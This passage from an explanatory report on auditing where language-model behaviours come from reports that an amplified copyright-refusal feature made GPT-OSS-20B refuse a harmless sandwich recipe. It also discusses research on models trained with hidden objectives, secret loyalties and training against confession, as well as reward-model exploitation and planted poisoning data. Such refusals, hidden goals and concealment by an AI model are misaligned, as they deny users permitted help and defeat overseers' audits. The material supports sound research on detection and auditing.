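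The researchers therefore checked exclusivity without using the crosscoder. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a feature, and steered each model with its own version of the feature. A language model rated the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. Scores therefore range from 1, when the feature steers both models towards the same subject, to 5, when the effects are unrelated. A score of 5 can also mean the map translated the feature badly.

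In Qwen, the researchers found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, but suppressing the feature made it answer more truthfully, and amplifying it made it write pro-government statements. In GPT-OSS-20B, they found a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted material, which they had not been looking for. Suppressing it made the model try to write out the lyrics of "Bohemian Rhapsody", though it mostly invented them. Amplifying it made the model treat a peanut butter and jelly sandwich recipe as copyrighted. All of these features had an exclusivity score of 5.

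Llama's feature for American exceptionalism also scored 5, but the evidence that it affects Llama's ordinary behaviour is weaker. Amplifying it turned balanced answers into assertions of American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect, so Llama's normal answers don't seem to depend on it. An auditor would need to show that Llama tends to assert American superiority without steering before asking where that tendency came from.

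Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026), a summary of the same research, states that the method "does not determine" the origin of the behaviours, which could result from deliberate training decisions or emerge unintentionally from the data. It also reports finding the Communist Party feature in five runs out of five and the American exceptionalism feature in four. These runs trained new dictionaries on the same finished models, with different random seeds or smaller exclusive sections, so they show how reliably the method finds a feature without showing how reliably any kind of training produces one.

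### Why a missing ancestor makes the question harder

Llama and Qwen don't share a starting point, so a difference between them could come from anything in the training of either model. The difference also doesn't show which model is unusual. Suppose both models learned from web text to assert American superiority, and Alibaba's post-training then removed the habit from Qwen. The crosscoder could find a feature exclusive to Llama even though Qwen's post-training created the difference.

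The auditor also can't use Qwen as the counterfactual, a Llama trained without the suspect examples, because Qwen differs from Llama in its architecture and tokenizer as well as its data.

Jiralerspong and Bricken also found a Communist Party feature in DeepSeek's model, which they count as a replication. But DeepSeek built that model by further training the pretrained version of Qwen3-8B, so the two models may have both inherited the feature from that version. If they did, the second finding is little evidence about DeepSeek's own choices. Alibaba has published the pretrained version, so an auditor could look for the feature there. If steering with the feature already produced pro-government text in that version, pretraining would be a likely source of the representation in both models, though the refusals could still have come from later training.

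Even that result would not establish the reasons. Alibaba might have chosen pro-government sources on purpose, or it might have collected ordinary Chinese web pages from which censors had already removed other views.

### What each kind of access can support

The table gives the strongest claim an auditor could usually make with each kind of access. In every row, the auditor also has the final weights. Retraining also requires the data, the starting checkpoint and the training recipe.

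| Access | Stage | Data | Process | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights only | Weak evidence, from reference models with known histories | Weak clues to the subject | Almost nothing | Nothing |
| An earlier checkpoint | Whether the behaviour appeared before or after it | Sometimes the subject of narrow training | Whether the earlier model could already produce the behaviour when steered | Nothing |
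| All checkpoints | The interval in which the behaviour appeared | Everything used in that interval remains possible | Whether the behaviour grew gradually and which features changed with it | Nothing |
| Training data | Only if the data are labelled by stage | A ranked list of suspects | Little | Circumstantial clues |
| The ability to retrain | Whether skipping a stage prevents the behaviour | Whether removing, replacing or adding a group of examples changes it | Whether another algorithm or setting changes it | Nothing |
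| Developers' records | The order of training | Sources, labels and filters | Algorithms and settings | Stated reasons and what staff knew |

Checkpoints and training data complement each other. In the OLMo 2 case, the checkpoints pointed to one training stage, and ranking that stage's data gave a list of possible causes to test by retraining.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested how much access to a model helps an audit. They trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models. Hoffend studied an open copy of this model organism. Four teams looked for what was wrong with the original model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send prompts to the model and did not find it.

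With only four teams, this is weak evidence that access mattered. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access. The three successful teams had both the weights and the data, so their success alone doesn't show which mattered more.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty or opposition to AI regulation. A language-model agent investigated each model and made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. An agent that could only chat with the model succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's activations. With this tool, a second language model wrote many openings for the target model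 to complete as raw text, outside the chat format.

How the models were trained strongly affected these results. The researchers had taught half of them their behaviour through documents describing it and the other half through example conversations. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. Among models trained with the less effective method, tools that read or changed activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% for those taught through documents, but made almost no difference for those taught through conversations. An auditor's failure to find a behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of its absence if the model could have learned it from conversations.

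Sheshadri and colleagues asked the agent only to identify each behaviour, but their models could also be used to test whether an audit can identify its origin. Each of the 14 behaviours appears in four models with different known training histories. Researchers could ask an auditor which history a model has, and random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Models trained on documents confess more readily, so researchers should also check whether activations predict the history more accurately than confession rates alone.

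### Why intent needs documents or testimony

A model's weights don't record why anyone chose the training examples, so an auditor who wants to establish intent needs the order commissioning the examples, the instructions to labellers, the grader's rubric, or an account from someone who was there. An instruction to labellers to prefer refusals when users ask for song lyrics would show that the developer wanted some refusals, but not that it also wanted the model to refuse lyrics long out of copyright.

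Developers can also release a model with a behaviour they noticed but never asked for, which is neither deliberate design nor a pure accident. An auditor wouldn't learn this from the training data, but might learn it from an internal test report written before the release.

Data can still provide circumstantial evidence. If thousands of examples pair the same odd phrase with insecure code, someone probably planted them. But the examples wouldn't show whether that person was an employee, worked for a supplier or had posted pages for web crawlers to collect.

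Auditors shouldn't assume that records are accurate either. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues found a probable error in the documentation of a Pythia model by testing the model itself. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that dataset documentation often turns improvised decisions into a neat story after the fact. Notes made at the time of a decision are therefore better evidence than a later explanation, and an auditor should check both against checkpoints or retraining where possible.

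A model's statements about its own history are poor evidence of that history. In one of Jiralerspong and Bricken's steering examples, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B said it was trained by OpenAI. The model might have learned this from answers written by an OpenAI model, or from the many web pages that quote ChatGPT. The statement is false, and it doesn't show which of these sources the model learned it from.

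### What developers have to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires the summary to cover every stage from pretraining to alignment and fine-tuning. It must also list large public datasets, the most important web domains, and any models on the market that generated synthetic data. But the developer reports the amount of text only as one of three ranges, and doesn't have to give the exact mix of sources or identify individual works.

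An auditor could learn little about the origin of a model's values from OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It puts the training text at more than 10 trillion tokens and names one large public dataset, Common Crawl. It describes the main web domains only by type, such as academic repositories and legal resources, and doesn't divide the data by training stage. If a developer had added 6,000 pieces of bad advice, each 500 tokens long, nothing in the summary would reveal them. They would make up less than 0.00003% of the text, but similar numbers of examples have made models broadly misaligned.

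OpenAI also applies the same summary to all later releases of the model. If a later release flattered users more than the first, an auditor couldn't use the summary to find out what had changed.

The entry on synthetic data is more useful. OpenAI names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that wrote training data, and states that Astra isn't a modification of a prior model. Subliminal learning seems to require the teacher and student to be built on the same model, so an early version of Astra would be more likely than these three to have passed on a hidden preference through unrelated text. The summary also mentions unnamed specialised internal models, which could include an early version of Astra.

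Other summaries have similar gaps. In August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Most developers that used Common Crawl didn't say which version, so an auditor couldn't work out which pages a model might have been trained on. By December, the lab had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models that seemed to need one but had none, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*.

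Better compliance would help an auditor only up to a point. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a framework for grading summaries, built around the Commission's template. A developer could earn the top grade by completing the template clearly and fully, but an auditor would still lack the individual training examples and their order.

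An auditor may not even have a training-data summary for the four models that Jiralerspong and Bricken compared. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek released their models before August 2025, and the Act gives developers of such models until August 2027 to publish a summary. The AI Accountability Lab lists the summary for the fourth model, GPT-OSS, as missing.

California has required a high-level summary of training data since January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to have met the requirement without revealing details of individual datasets. xAI challenged the law as a threat to its trade secrets and free speech. A federal court denied the challenge in March, and the company is appealing. Orr points out that knowing what is in a dataset is little help in understanding why someone included it.

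Regulators can ask for more than the public sees. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers and run its own evaluations. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August and has opened a whistleblower channel. These powers could produce the documents and testimony that a finding about intent needs, but a demand for documents won't produce reasons that nobody wrote down. Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers don't have to disclose their safety choices as decisions, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation or when to stop testing.

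### A model finding

An auditor's report should separate what the tests showed from what the auditor concluded, so that readers can see which statements depend on an assumption. A finding based on the published comparison of GPT-OSS-20B might read:

GPT-OSS-20B often refuses requests for copyrighted text that DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B attempts to fulfil. Suppressing one feature in GPT-OSS-20B stopped the refusals, and amplifying it made the model refuse harmless requests, including one for a sandwich recipe. An auditor can infer with high confidence that the model normally relies on this feature when it refuses requests for copyrighted text. The model probably learned to refuse them in post-training, but the auditor should have only moderate confidence in this inference because it rests on how developers usually train chat models, not on a comparison of checkpoints. The auditor still wouldn't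 know which examples taught the refusals, whether people or another model wrote those examples, or whether OpenAI wanted the model to refuse these requests. An earlier checkpoint could be used to test the inference about post-training, and retraining on changed data could identify examples that matter. Establishing what OpenAI wanted would require its records or testimony from its staff.
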